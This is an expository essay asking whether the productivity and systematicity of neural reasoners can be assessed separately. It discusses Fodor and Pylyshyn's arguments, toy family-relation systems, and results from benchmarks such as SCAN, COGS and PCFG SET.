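# Productivity and Systematicity in Neural Reasoners: Can They Be Assessed Separately?

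## What productivity and systematicity are, and three senses of assessing them separately

Philosophers and cognitive scientists attribute productivity and systematicity to human language and thought, and AI researchers look for both in neural networks. Productivity is the ability to handle structures longer or deeper than any encountered before, in principle without limit. A listener shows it when she follows a sentence with more clauses than any she has heard. Systematicity is the ability to handle new combinations of known parts and rules, so that someone who understands some structures also understands related ones. For example, a listener who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John" for that reason.

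The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn discussed productivity and systematicity together in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They were arguing against neural networks as a theory of the mind, and they traced both abilities to the same source, thoughts with reusable parts. Later researchers wrote separate tests for each ability. Whether such tests can assess the two separately depends on which of three easily confused senses of "separately" is meant.

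### Parts, wholes and the two abilities

A constituent is a part of a structured expression that can recur in other expressions, in the same role or a different one. "John" is a constituent of both "John loves Mary", where he loves, and "Mary loves John", where he is loved. A run of neighbouring words is not always a constituent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004, revised 2025) gives the example of "the book fell", which is a constituent of "the boy believed the book fell" but not of "the boy who put the note in the book fell".

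Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. The two sentences about John and Mary contain the same words but differ in meaning because the words are arranged differently. Idioms are the standard exception. As Fodor and Pylyshyn observe, knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help much in understanding "the man kicked the bucket". Compositionality is a property of a language or a system of representations, whereas productivity and systematicity are abilities of its user.

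The nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built is the usual illustration of productivity. Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, sets out the series. It starts with the house alone, and each new line adds a clause, first about the malt that lay in the house, then the rat that ate the malt, then the cat that killed the rat. Adding another clause always produces another English sentence. People will only ever utter a finite number of these sentences, so "in principle without limit" is an idealisation, and a sceptic can reject it. Fodor and Pylyshyn defend it partly by noting that people do better with more time, more motivation or a pencil and paper, which suggests that the limit lies in their resources and not in what they know.

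Some writers use "productivity" much more widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from speakers' ability to understand complex expressions they have never met, and treats the appeal to infinity as unnecessary. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) also counts the use of words in new contexts as productivity. It tests whether people and language models that learn an invented verb in the active voice can extend it to the passive. On this wide usage, understanding "Mary loves John" for the first time already exercises productivity, and systematicity is one variety of it, so there is little to assess separately. Separate assessment is a substantive question only on a narrower usage. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, note that many researchers restricted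 "productivity" to unbounded inputs and outputs to distinguish it from systematicity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes a similar separation by listing productivity, infinity and systematicity as three distinct properties.

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate systematicity by contrasting knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A traveller can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each sentence is learned separately. Native speakers do not have gaps like that. Aizawa suggests reading the connection between the two capacities as counterfactual dependence, meaning that the speaker would not have one without the other. This is a stronger condition than having both, which could happen by luck or by memorising both sentences.

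*On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* (Johnson, 2004) quotes a more exact definition from the philosopher Robert Cummins. A system is systematic if, whenever it can process a sentence, it can process that sentence's variants. The variants come from permuting the sentence's constituents or, in a stronger version, from substituting constituents of the same grammatical category. Johnson doubts that any natural language satisfies the stronger version. For example, "put" and "stow" are both verbs of placing, but "stow" can't replace "put" in "John put his gear down".

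Fodor and Pylyshyn add a related property, inferential coherence, which means that minds able to draw some inferences can draw others of the same logical form. They expect, for example, never to find a mind that infers P from "P and Q and R" but cannot infer P from "P and Q".

### Training, splits and chain of thought

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, an algorithm uses examples to adjust the weights so that the network's outputs move closer to the right answers. Researchers then fix the weights and test the network on items it has not seen. A neural reasoner is a network of any size that draws conclusions in several steps, either after training on the task or in response to a prompt.

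The meaning of a test score depends on how the data are split into training and test sets. In a random split, the test items closely resemble the training items, so a high score is weak evidence of either productivity or systematicity. A length test targets productivity by using only test items that are longer or deeper than anything in training. A recombination test targets systematicity by using test items that combine known parts in ways absent from training.

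SCAN, a set of 20,910 written commands that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, has all three kinds of split. As Vegner and colleagues describe them, one split is random, and another tests the network on commands that require longer action sequences than any in training. The third withholds combinations. For example, the training data contain "run" only by itself but also contain "look twice", and the network is tested on "run twice". Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) state the condition for such a test more exactly in *Compositionality decomposed*. The training data must contain both words *a* and *b* but never in the same context, while the rest of the data makes the pair *a b* plausible.

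*CLUTRR* (Sinha et al., 2019) tests reasoning with generated short stories about families, from which a system must infer a kinship relation that the story does not state. As *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes the benchmark, the chains now run from two to ten stated relations, and systems train on short chains and are tested on all lengths. The longer stories are designed to test length, but the literature has no settled name for what they measure. An early version, *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoning* (2018), called training on k supporting facts and testing on more than k "combinatorial generalization", while *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes poor results on the longer chains as a failure to reason systematically. Readers who see "systematic" in a paper on relational reasoning therefore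 have to check how the training and test data were split.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate reasoning steps that a large language model writes before its answer. Given a family tree and the question "Who is the mother of the father of the mother of Ann?", a model might write that Ann's mother is Beth, that Beth's father is Carl and that Carl's mother is Dora, and then answer "Dora". Each line requires only one step, so the text helps the model in some of the ways that pencil and paper help a person.

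### Four systems for a language of two words

Questions like the one about Ann are enough to distinguish the two definitions. Suppose a language has only two relations, "mother of" and "father of", and the task is to find the right person in a family tree. Each position in a chain allows two choices, so there are 2^k chains of length k. There are 14 chains of length three or less (2 + 4 + 8), 16 of length four and 1,024 of length ten.

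The first imaginary system is a phrase book that lists whole chains, each with the place in the family tree it picks out. Suppose it has seven entries, including "mother of father of" but not "father of mother of". The entries can't be used to produce an eighth, so the phrase book is neither productive nor systematic.

A hypothetical bounded combiner has the two relations and a rule for applying one after another, but the rule stops after three applications. It handles all 14 chains up to length three and nothing longer, so it is systematic but not productive.

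A line-climber has the opposite profile, productive but not systematic. One routine goes up the maternal line, one step for every "mother of", and a separate routine does the same for the paternal line. The system cannot switch lines midway. It can therefore follow "mother of mother of mother of…" to any length but cannot follow "mother of father of", so its gap first appears at length two.

Finally, a full grammar applies whichever relation comes next to whatever person it has reached, without limit, and has both properties.

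| System | Length 1 (2 chains) | Length 2 (4) | Length 3 (8) | Length 4 (16) | Length 10 (1,024) | Systematic? | Productive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase book | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Bounded combiner | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Line-climber | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Full grammar | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1,024 | Yes | Yes |

Once the seven missing entries are added, the phrase book gives exactly the same answers as the bounded combiner, but the two still differ in what happens when a part is removed. Removing "mother of" from the combiner eliminates 11 of the 14 chains, leaving the three that consist of "father of" alone, whereas removing one entry from the enlarged phrase book leaves the other 13 intact. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, make this point with a language of four sentences, aRa,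 aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of all four is complete in behaviour, but nothing in the list explains why it should be complete. Vegner and colleagues distinguish behavioural systematicity, which is systematic performance on tasks, from representational systematicity, which is having internal states with reusable constituents that produce the performance. The enlarged phrase book has at most the behavioural kind.

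For the combiner, "nothing longer" has to mean that the rule itself stops at length four. If it stopped there only for lack of memory, and scratch paper would let it reach lengths five and six, then by Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasoning it had a productive competence all along. In a footnote, they say they would not be surprised by a related case, a mind that manages a short inference but fails a much longer one of the same logical type.

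The verdicts in the last two columns also depend on which version of Cummins's definition one uses. Under permutation alone the line-climber passes, because reordering "mother of mother of" gives the same chain, so no variant is missing. It fails only under substitution, when "father of" replaces one "mother of". But if substitution covers phrases as well as single words, the bounded combiner fails too. Replacing the last "mother of" in a chain of three with "mother of father of" gives a chain of four, and repeating this lengthens the chain without limit. The four-way contrast therefore holds for the version in which a single relation replaces a single relation and the length stays the same. Even this version would be awkward to state for English, which, as Johnson remarks, can form words like "great-great-grandmother" without end. The toy language avoids this problem because it has two words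 and no way of making more.

### Three senses of "separately"

In the conceptual sense, the question is whether either property can be defined without the other, so that having one does not entail having the other. The toy case shows that this is possible, provided that substitution goes word for word, because the bounded combiner and the line-climber are both coherent and a programmer could write either in a few lines. Fodor and Pylyshyn relied on this much independence when they aimed their argument from systematicity at readers who deny that thought is productive. Aizawa illustrates it with a mind that has exactly four thoughts about John and Mary, which can depend on one another even though there are finitely many. Conversely, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* defines productivity so broadly that a logic with infinitely many unstructured sentence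 letters qualifies, even though the letters have no parts to recombine. No finite brain or network could store such a logic, but the definition does not require that one could.

The operational sense concerns whether a researcher can design tests that vary one property while holding the other fixed. In the toy language, it is easy to test new combinations without increasing length. Nine of the 14 short chains never place "father of" directly before "mother of". If a network is trained on those nine and tested on the other five, no test item is longer than the longest training item. Testing greater length without new combinations is harder. If the network is trained on all 14 chains and tested on the 16 chains of length four, each of the 16 is also a combination it has not seen. Hupkes and colleagues accept that their own productivity test also requires recombination, but say that it focuses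 on length.

Averaging over chains creates a further difficulty. The line-climber is productive by definition, yet it gets 2 of 16 chains right at length four and 2 of 1,024 at length ten, about 0.2%. On an ordinary length test it would score almost as low as the phrase book, and only a breakdown by type of chain would reveal the difference. The toy case therefore leaves the operational question open. If anything, it shows that defining the two properties separately does not guarantee that tests can separate them.

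An experiment with real networks supports this. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) argue that productivity is not necessary for systematic generalisation, because a network can generalise systematically within the lengths it trained on. They trained seven Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to find a sequence of moves that turns one 6 × 6 board of digits into another. Training sequences had one to nine moves. The largest network solved about 80% of an ordinary test set that ran up to twelve moves. On boards designed so that moves interact, it solved only 54% of the problems built from five to eight moves, all within the training range. A test of length alone would have missed this weakness. But the result does not isolate recombination either, because moves that cancel or hide one another also leave fewer clues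 on the board for working backwards.

The empirical question is whether any real system has one property without the other. Evidence for this would be a dissociation, a result in which a system does well on a test of one property and badly on a test of the other. The toy case cannot show whether training ever produces a line-climber, or whether people or language models resemble a bounded combiner. Even if no real system had one property without the other, the two would still be conceptually distinct, just as hearts and kidneys would be different organs even if every animal with a heart also had kidneys. The empirical question depends on the operational one, because a dissociation between two tests is evidence about two abilities only if each test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

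The main views emphasize different senses. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that the two properties are distinct but have a single explanation, a system of structured mental representations. Hupkes and colleagues divide compositionality into five components, including these two, and hold that behavioural tests can examine them independently. Vegner and colleagues conjecture that productivity depends on systematicity, so that a system with only the weakest form of systematicity has no productivity and one with the strongest form is fully productive. Goodale and Mascarenhas hold that success on tasks cannot by itself establish systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 sense, because that sense concerns why a mind has all of the related abilities together.

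## Fodor and Pylyshyn: two properties, one explanation

In the 1980s many psychologists took up neural networks as models of the mind, an approach called connectionism. Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed with them that the mind has internal states that represent the world, but disagreed over whether those representations have parts. On the view they call classical, the mental representation of "P and Q" literally contains a representation of P, and thinking consists of operations that depend on this structure. A single operation can therefore infer P from "P and Q", whatever P and Q are about. As Fodor and Pylyshyn describe the networks of the time, one node stands for "P and Q" and another for P, and activity in the first can excite the second, but the first does not contain the second. The labels on the nodes are there for the reader and don't affect how the network runs.

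### The argument from productivity

The older of their two main arguments for parts comes from the linguistics of Noam Chomsky. It has four steps.

1. A person can think indefinitely many thoughts, if one sets aside limits of time, memory and attention.
2. A person is finite, so she cannot store a separate unstructured representation for each thought.
3. She must therefore build representations from a finite stock of parts, using rules that apply again to their own results (recursion). What each part stands for fixes what the whole stands for.
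4. Representations built in this way have constituents. Connectionist representations have none, so at the level of thought the mind is not a connectionist network.

The first step is the idealisation behind the phrase "in principle without limit". Fodor and Pylyshyn compare knowing a language with knowing how to add, which covers sums too long to finish in a lifetime. Besides the evidence from pencil and paper, they give a methodological reason for idealising. A theorist who must explain only a finite ability can cheat by storing every answer in a table. Idealising to an unlimited ability rules that out, because the theorist must then separate the method for solving a problem from the resources available to carry it out.

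They think networks lack this separation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a fixed set of instructions and a tape on which it reads and writes symbols. With more tape, it can handle longer problems using the same instructions. A connectionist network has no tape. Its memory consists of its units and connections, so adding memory means adding units, which changes the connections and therefore the structure of the computation. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that a network cannot have an expandable memory and so cannot be productive. This seems right for a network on its own, but not for one that can write things down and read them back, as a language model does with a chain of thought.

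David Rumelhart and James McClelland, the leading connectionists of the day, rejected the first step. Their example was "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", in which the girl hit the boy, the boy kissed the man and the man moved. Linguists call this structure centre-embedding, because each clause sits in the middle of another. The sentence is grammatical, and a program with recursive rules can parse it easily, but people parse it very badly. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that recursive capacities are not "of the essence of human computation".

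Fodor and Pylyshyn again attribute the difficulty to limited resources. Centre-embedding places especially heavy demands on them, since a reader of the example has to hold three unfinished subjects in mind before reaching the first verb. Children can follow "The House That Jack Built", which is also recursive, so recursion itself can't be what makes the example hard. To deny that linguistic abilities are productive, Rumelhart and McClelland would have to show that people can't parse any recursive structures.

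McClelland and Kawamoto suggested that a listener might handle a sentence like the rhyme phrase by phrase, attaching each phrase to its neighbours without ever recovering the recursive structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn counter with a question that begins with "where" and ends with "move to", with clauses about a man, a cat, a rat and a girl in between. Readers connect the first word to the last without much effort, although attaching neighbouring phrases would not link them.

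These replies refute the argument from centre-embedding, but they do not establish the premise. People easily follow four or five nested clauses, but no set of observations could show whether the underlying ability is unlimited or just large. Fodor and Pylyshyn more or less admit this. They say that an idealisation has to be justified by the successful science it leads to in the long run. They believe this one has been, in linguistics and in theories of reasoning, but the connectionists were not persuaded.

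### From "not finite" to "not punctate"

Rumelhart and McClelland seemed to concede that a network could be recursive only indirectly, by implementing a classical machine. That left only the premise about unlimited capacity in dispute, and an opponent could reject it. Fodor and Pylyshyn declare the status of productivity arguments "moot" and look for a premise that nobody can reject. They choose systematicity, which they say gives "the same conclusion, but from a weaker premise".

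The new argument needs little grammar. Suppose English allows sentences that consist of a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase, and that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a transitive verb. This grammar produces four sentences, including "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", and anyone who has mastered it can understand all four. If sentences had no parts, understanding one would give no reason to expect understanding of another, just as knowing the word "rabbit" doesn't bring knowledge of the word "tree". Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thoughts show the same connections as sentences, so mental representations must have parts too.

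The productivity argument does not require a language to have infinitely many sentences. Aizawa traces this point to Chomsky, who in the 1950s considered what would follow if English sentences did have a maximum length. A grammarian could then list them all, but the list would be too complex to be useful. In this tradition, the important fact is that speakers extrapolate, which needs explaining even if the number of sentences they can form is limited. In Aizawa's illustration, a speaker with two names and the verb "loves" has four sentences. After hearing "John likes Mary" she has eight, and after learning the passive she has sixteen.

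According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, productivity arguments start from the claim that nobody has a finite intellectual competence, while systematicity arguments start from the claim that nobody has a "punctate" one. A punctate mind would be a set of separate abilities, such as the ability to think seventy-four unrelated thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the second claim to animals. A creature that could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn the reverse, would be odd enough to need a special explanation based on its way of life.

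The four imaginary systems from the toy language of "mother of" and "father of" show how much the two claims differ. The phrase book is finite and punctate. The bounded combiner is finite but not punctate, which is why someone who rejects infinite capacity can still accept the argument from systematicity. The line-climber is not finite, and it is not punctate either, since its abilities fall into two orderly series, but it cannot mix the two relations. Not being punctate is therefore a weaker condition than passing every substitution, and some of the later disputes about systematicity depend on which condition a critic means.

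### Inferences from two, three and four conjuncts

Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same reasoning to inference, and length matters here too. The classical account explains inferential coherence by a single operation that detaches P from both "P and Q" and "P and Q and R". A network with a separate node for each conjunction does not guarantee this coherence. An engineer could wire one to simplify conjunctions of one, three or five parts but not two, four or six, or to simplify only premises it acquired on a particular day of the week. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that such minds do not exist, and that nobody can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went" and from "John and Mary and Susan and Sally went", but not from "John and Mary and Susan went".

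They present all this as a close relative of systematicity. But the premises differ in their number of conjuncts, which is a matter of length. Suppose a researcher trains a network on conjunctions of two and four parts and tests it on three. This is not a length test in the usual sense, because no test item is longer than the longest training item. It isn't a clean recombination test either, because the network was not trained on conjunctions of that size. If she trains it on two and three parts and tests it on four, the same rule and the same kind of premise make a length test. To test recombination alone, she would have to hold the number of conjuncts fixed, for example at three, and change which sentences fill the places or which of them the network has to detach.

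Fodor and Pylyshyn saw part of the difficulty. In a footnote, they excuse failures on much longer inferences. Their short example infers A from "A or B" and "not B", while their long one rules out four of five options and infers the fifth. A mind that draws the longer inference but fails the shorter one is therefore a counterexample to their prediction, whereas a mind that draws only the shorter one may just lack memory. They do not say how much longer an inference has to be before this excuse applies. The failures that a length test records appear to be the ones the footnote excuses.

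### Is there an infinity to explain?

Linguists have since challenged the premise of the productivity argument in several ways. *Recursion, Infinity, and Modeling* (2010) identifies a circularity in how people defend it. Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002) derived the infinity of language from recursion, while other arguments justify recursion by saying that a finite set of rules has to generate infinitely many sentences. The paper concludes that infinity is a modelling choice and not something that linguists have derived. Some linguists avoid this choice by writing a grammar as a finite set of conditions that any sentence must meet, which can leave open how many sentences meet them.

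Fodor and Pylyshyn had partly anticipated this. In another footnote they say that unlimited capacity need not be a basic assumption. It can follow from the theory that captures the most generalisations with the fewest principles. A rule that adds a clause is simpler without a stopping point, so the simplest grammar has no longest sentence. This avoids the circle, but it makes unlimited capacity a result of the theory, so it can't also be independent evidence for it. The evidence has to come from the generalisations themselves, and an argument from those is already close to an argument from systematicity.

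The step from finite means to recursion is also open to doubt. Luuk and Luuk, in *Natural language*, argue that iteration, the simple repetition of a step, accounts for human language and arithmetic as well as recursion does and generally requires fewer resources. They add that the supposed infinity is only our imagining that embedding or stringing together could go on forever. Kornai (2014), in *Resolving the infinitude controversy*, accepts a simple inductive argument that natural languages have infinitely many sentences, but he also reports clear evidence that some, including Dyirbal and Pirahã, seem to lack recursive devices entirely. He argues that in information-theoretic terms these languages are neither exceptional nor inferior.

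These criticisms don't threaten the claim that representations have parts. A speaker who only iterates still strings words together, and a speaker of a language without recursion presumably still distinguishes who saw whom. A language can also lack a device that its speakers' thoughts have. So the criticisms mostly support the decision to change premises. But they cast doubt on the idea that one mechanism produces both abilities. If repetition is enough for unlimited length, a system could achieve it with something much simpler than the general rules that let it recombine parts, as the line-climber does.

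### Is thought systematic?

Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that no one could plausibly deny that linguistic capacities are systematic, but Johnson does deny it. *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* gives other counterexamples besides "put" and "stow". English speakers say "Alice showed Martha the book" but not "Alice described Martha the book", although the verbs are close in grammar and meaning. The difference has to do with sound, since this construction tends to take verbs with stress on the first syllable. English speakers also say "The basket is full" but not "John is fond", because "fond" needs a complement.

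A defender might answer that "show" and "describe" belong to different categories, so the rule doesn't imply that one can replace the other. Johnson replies that if we can draw categories as finely as we like, we can make every language systematic. He imagines a network that accepts "John loves Sue" but rejects "Sue loves John". With sufficiently odd categories, this network has also learned a systematic language, though not English. The claim that language is systematic is then either false or empty.

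Johnson finds only two reasons that anyone gives for calling thought systematic, its likeness to language and plain intuition, and he trusts neither. As a counterexample, he says he can imagine a small black box inside a large glass sphere but not the large sphere inside the small box. This example is weak because Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim is about what people can think, not what they can picture, and anyone can think the thought that the sphere is inside the box, if only to reject it.

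Aizawa has a better general reply. Fodor and Pylyshyn said it was uncertain how systematic natural languages are, and Fodor wrote in 1987 that "just a little systematicity" would be enough to embarrass his opponents. Aizawa takes the task to be explaining why there are as many connections between thoughts as there are, however patchy they turn out to be. That task remains, because Johnson's list shows that verbs of broadly the same kind do not always fit the same sentences, but it includes no example of a speaker who understands "John loves the girl" without understanding "the girl loves John". Johnson even suspects there is some truth in the remark that nobody's language consists of sixty-seven unrelated sentences, though he thinks a creature with a tiny vocabulary might come close.

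He says that many instances of systematicity depend a good deal on how speakers sort words into kinds and little on recursive syntax, and this point matters more here than the counterexamples. When a speaker hears a new verb and classes it with "love", she can form many new sentences, none of them longer than the old ones. If he is right, the two abilities share their constituents but not all of their mechanisms, since productivity needs a rule that can apply to its own output and systematicity needs categories that are general enough. Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept this and keep their argument for constituents, but "one explanation" would then mean one shared ingredient.

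### The rival explanations and the dilemma

Even if thought is systematic, a classical architecture may not explain why. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an objection by Aizawa, who uses the example of a Turing machine with a compositional language and the symbols John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. A programmer could easily make the machine produce "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John", so compositionality does not entail systematicity. Fodor and his later co-author Brian McLaughlin complained that connectionist theory is "absolutely indifferent" between systematic and unsystematic networks, but the same complaint seems to apply to classical theory, which allows both systematic and unsystematic programs.

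The usual defence is that the classical explanation, even if it entails nothing, is the least contrived. Aizawa reconstructs this defence by separating two facts: some thoughts depend on each other, and those thoughts are also about the same things. An engineer can wire a network so that it represents *a*R*b* only if it also represents *b*R*a*, but she could just as easily pair *a*R*b* with the unrelated *z*S*q*. On the classical account, the second fact follows from the first. A mind that loses its concept of John loses both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and both are about John. This is a good argument against the view that the mind stores each thought as an unstructured symbol. It is weaker against the objection about Turing machines, because the classicist still has to assume that the mind's rules are general and have no odd exceptions, even though that may well be the more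 natural assumption.

Others doubt that explaining systematicity requires anything as specific as a language of thought. According to *Systematicity and The Cognition of Structured Domain*, any complete scheme of representation, classical or not, can explain systematicity, because a scheme that covers a whole domain covers every variant within it. The enlarged phrase book with all 14 short chains is complete in this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn would call this explanation unprincipled, but the paper replies that their complaint makes the dispute less empirical. Cummins, whose definition of systematicity Johnson borrowed, also accuses them of begging the question, since "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" look like rearrangements of each other only to someone who already models thoughts on sentences. *On begging the systematicity question* (2005) answers that the evidence is about which thoughts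 go together and does not presuppose that thoughts have structure. Connectionist explanations are therefore possible, though the article expects them to be ad hoc.

Another suggestion is that thought inherits its systematicity from language. Aizawa objects that the number of sentences grows so quickly with vocabulary that thought could hardly match them unless it also combined parts. If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right that animals think systematically, the suggestion fails for the simpler reason that animals have no language to inherit systematicity from.

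This leaves the connectionist with a dilemma. She can stipulate that all natural networks happen to be systematic, but Fodor and Pylyshyn insist that she must also name a mechanism that makes them so, and the only one they know of is classical architecture. If her network lacks that architecture, she has not explained systematicity, and if it has it, the network merely implements a symbol system. They compare such a network to the VAX, a computer of the period, whose circuits also pass excitation between threshold elements. Nobody takes this as evidence against the symbols in the VAX's programs. Fodor and Pylyshyn don't object to networks as an account of how brains carry out symbolic thinking, only to calling that account a new theory of the mind. Connectionists could also limit their claims to the mental processes that consist of statistical inference.

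*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) restates the argument, including the option of implementation, and maintains that neural networks lack human-like systematic compositionality. Lake and Baroni say that a network they trained by a method called meta-learning for compositionality matches human systematicity, but Goodale and Mascarenhas found that it struggled to learn rules even slightly different from those in its training data. This is evidence against only one model, and other networks might do better, though they would still face the dilemma. Its second horn, implementation, defeats a psychologist who hoped to do without symbols, but an engineer who wanted a machine that reasons may be content with a symbol system made of network parts.

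### What a shared cause predicts about test scores

Fodor and Pylyshyn designed no benchmarks, and, as Vegner and colleagues stress, they were describing a system of mental representations, not performance on a task. Their view still has consequences for testing. They treat the two properties as distinct, and when they sum up, they call the arguments from systematicity, compositionality and inference "really much the same" but omit productivity. But they explain both properties by structured representations and operations that respond to the structure, so they should expect the two to occur together. A system with constituents should pass recombination tests and, with enough memory, length tests, while a system without them should fail both, apart from what it has memorised.

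The two possible dissociations differ in how much they challenge Fodor and Pylyshyn's single explanation. A system that recombines well but fails on long items is consistent with it. Such a system may only be short of resources, which a researcher can check by supplying more time or memory without further training. Or it may be a bounded combiner, which their argument from systematicity allows for. The reverse pattern would be harder for them to explain. A system that handles any length but cannot put known parts into new combinations must handle length through something other than general rules over constituents, perhaps bare repetition. If such systems were common, the case for a shared cause would be much weaker.

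## The case for separate tests

Hupkes and colleagues argue that researchers would learn something by measuring productivity and systematicity separately, even if structured representations explain both. By 2019, experiments on whether neural networks are "compositional" had produced conflicting answers, partly because the experimenters meant different things by the word. Some checked whether a network applies rules to new cases, while others checked whether it follows nested structure or divides its input into reusable parts. Hupkes and colleagues took five aspects of compositionality from linguistics and philosophy and designed a behavioural test for each, so that a single score would not hide a network's particular strengths and weaknesses.

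Besides systematicity and productivity, the five include substitutivity (treating synonyms alike), localism (working out the parts of an expression before the whole) and overgeneralisation (applying a rule even to its exceptions while learning). Separating systematicity from productivity is consistent with Fodor and Pylyshyn's single explanation for both, since one cause can have two measurable effects. But separate tests are useful only if they sometimes lead a researcher to different conclusions.

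### SCAN and COGS

SCAN already had a similar division. Its commands use 13 words, and a network has to translate each command into a sequence built from six actions. "Jump twice" becomes two jumps, and "jump around right" becomes four right turns with a jump after each. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) tried 180 designs of recurrent networks, which read their input one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. The table shows the accuracy of the best design overall and of the best design for each split.

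| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best design overall | Best design for this split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Length | 16,990, with up to 22 actions | 3,920, with 24 to 48 actions | 13.8% | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" held out | "Turn left" only by itself | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| "Jump" held out | "Jump" only by itself | "Jump" in combinations | 0.08% | 1.2% |

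On the random split, training on just 4% of the commands was enough for about 93% accuracy on new ones. On the length split, almost all the successes came from the shortest test sequences.

The recombination tests for the two held-out phrases had the same design, but their scores differ by about 90 points, with the length score in between. They differ because the action for "turn left" occurs all over the training data, for example in the translation of "walk left", so the networks saw how it combines with other actions, while the jump action occurs only in answer to "jump". When Lake and Baroni added some combined "jump" commands to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38% with eight examples, 78% with 16 and 88% with 32. The network generalised gradually, whereas they expected a system that follows rules to generalise either completely or not at all.

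*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) followed, and is closer to English. The network translates a sentence into a logical formula that records who did what to whom. *COGS* leaves 21 kinds of gap in the training data and has 1,000 test sentences for each. Eighteen of the 21 are lexical, meaning that the test puts a familiar word in a familiar structure where the network has not seen it. For example, the training data contain "hedgehog" only as a subject, but the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog".

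The other three cases are structural, meaning that the sentence structure itself is new. Two involve deeper nesting. Training sentences have at most two levels of nesting, and test sentences have three to twelve, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced". In the third, a phrase with a modifier moves from object to subject. The network trains on sentences like "Noah ate the cake on the plate" and must then interpret "The cake on the table burned".

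Kim and Linzen's Transformers averaged 35% over the 21 cases, and their two types of recurrent network averaged 16% and 32%, although all scored at least 96% on ordinary test sentences. On the three structural cases, every score was at or near zero.

The structural cases test both productivity and systematicity. The two nesting cases are length tests, but "The cake on the table burned" is a recombination test, and it was as hard for the networks as the nesting cases. Most cases are lexical, so a network that solved every lexical case and no structural one would score 86%. A good total score on COGS is therefore little evidence that a network can handle length. A later benchmark, SLOG, adds 17 structural cases to correct this imbalance, and *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) lists six of them as tests of nesting depth.

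### How PCFG SET works

Hupkes and colleagues wanted a task without idioms or exceptions, so that composition would certainly matter. In PCFG SET, named after the probabilistic context-free grammar that generates it, each input is an instruction for editing strings of symbols and the output is the edited string. The grammar has very few rules:

- S → F1 S
- S → F2 S , S
- S → X
- X → X X, or a single symbol

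S stands for a whole expression, F1 for a function with one argument, F2 for a function with two, and X for a string such as A B C. S occurs on both sides of the first two rules, so functions can nest inside one another without limit.

Six functions take one argument. "Copy" returns the string unchanged, "reverse" writes it backwards, "shift" moves the first symbol to the end, "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols, "repeat" writes the string twice, and "echo" writes the last symbol one extra time. Four functions take two arguments. "Append" joins two strings, "prepend" joins them in the opposite order, and "remove_first" and "remove_second" delete one of the two.

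Take the expression "append swap F G H , repeat I J". Its value comes from working outwards from the strings:

1. "Swap F G H" exchanges the outer symbols and gives H G F.
2. "Repeat I J" gives I J I J.
3. "Append" joins the two results and gives H G F I J I J.

The basic data set has about 100,000 expressions over 520 symbols. Hupkes and colleagues adjusted the grammar's probabilities so that the expressions matched English sentences in a translation corpus in length and depth. To discourage memorising, they never used the same string argument twice. An answer counts as correct only if every symbol is right.

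The systematicity test holds out four pairs of neighbouring functions from training: "swap repeat", "append remove_second", "repeat remove_second" and "append swap". Every expression containing one of these pairs goes into the test set, leaving about 82,000 expressions for training and 10,000 for testing. Both members of a pair can still occur in the same training expression if they are not neighbours. For instance, "repeat reverse remove_second A B , C D" is allowed because "reverse" separates "repeat" from "remove_second".

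The productivity test divides the data by the number of functions instead. About 81,000 expressions with up to eight functions form the training set, and about 11,000 with nine to 35 form the test set. The expression in the worked example has three functions and contains "append swap", so it belongs to the training set in the productivity test and to the test set in the systematicity test.

### Three networks in the same order

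Hupkes and colleagues trained a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a Transformer. A convolutional network combines neighbouring symbols in small windows and then combines the results, while a Transformer can relate any two symbols directly. The scores are proportions of correct answers, averaged over three training runs.

| Test | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
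| Ordinary test set | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Systematicity | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Productivity | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

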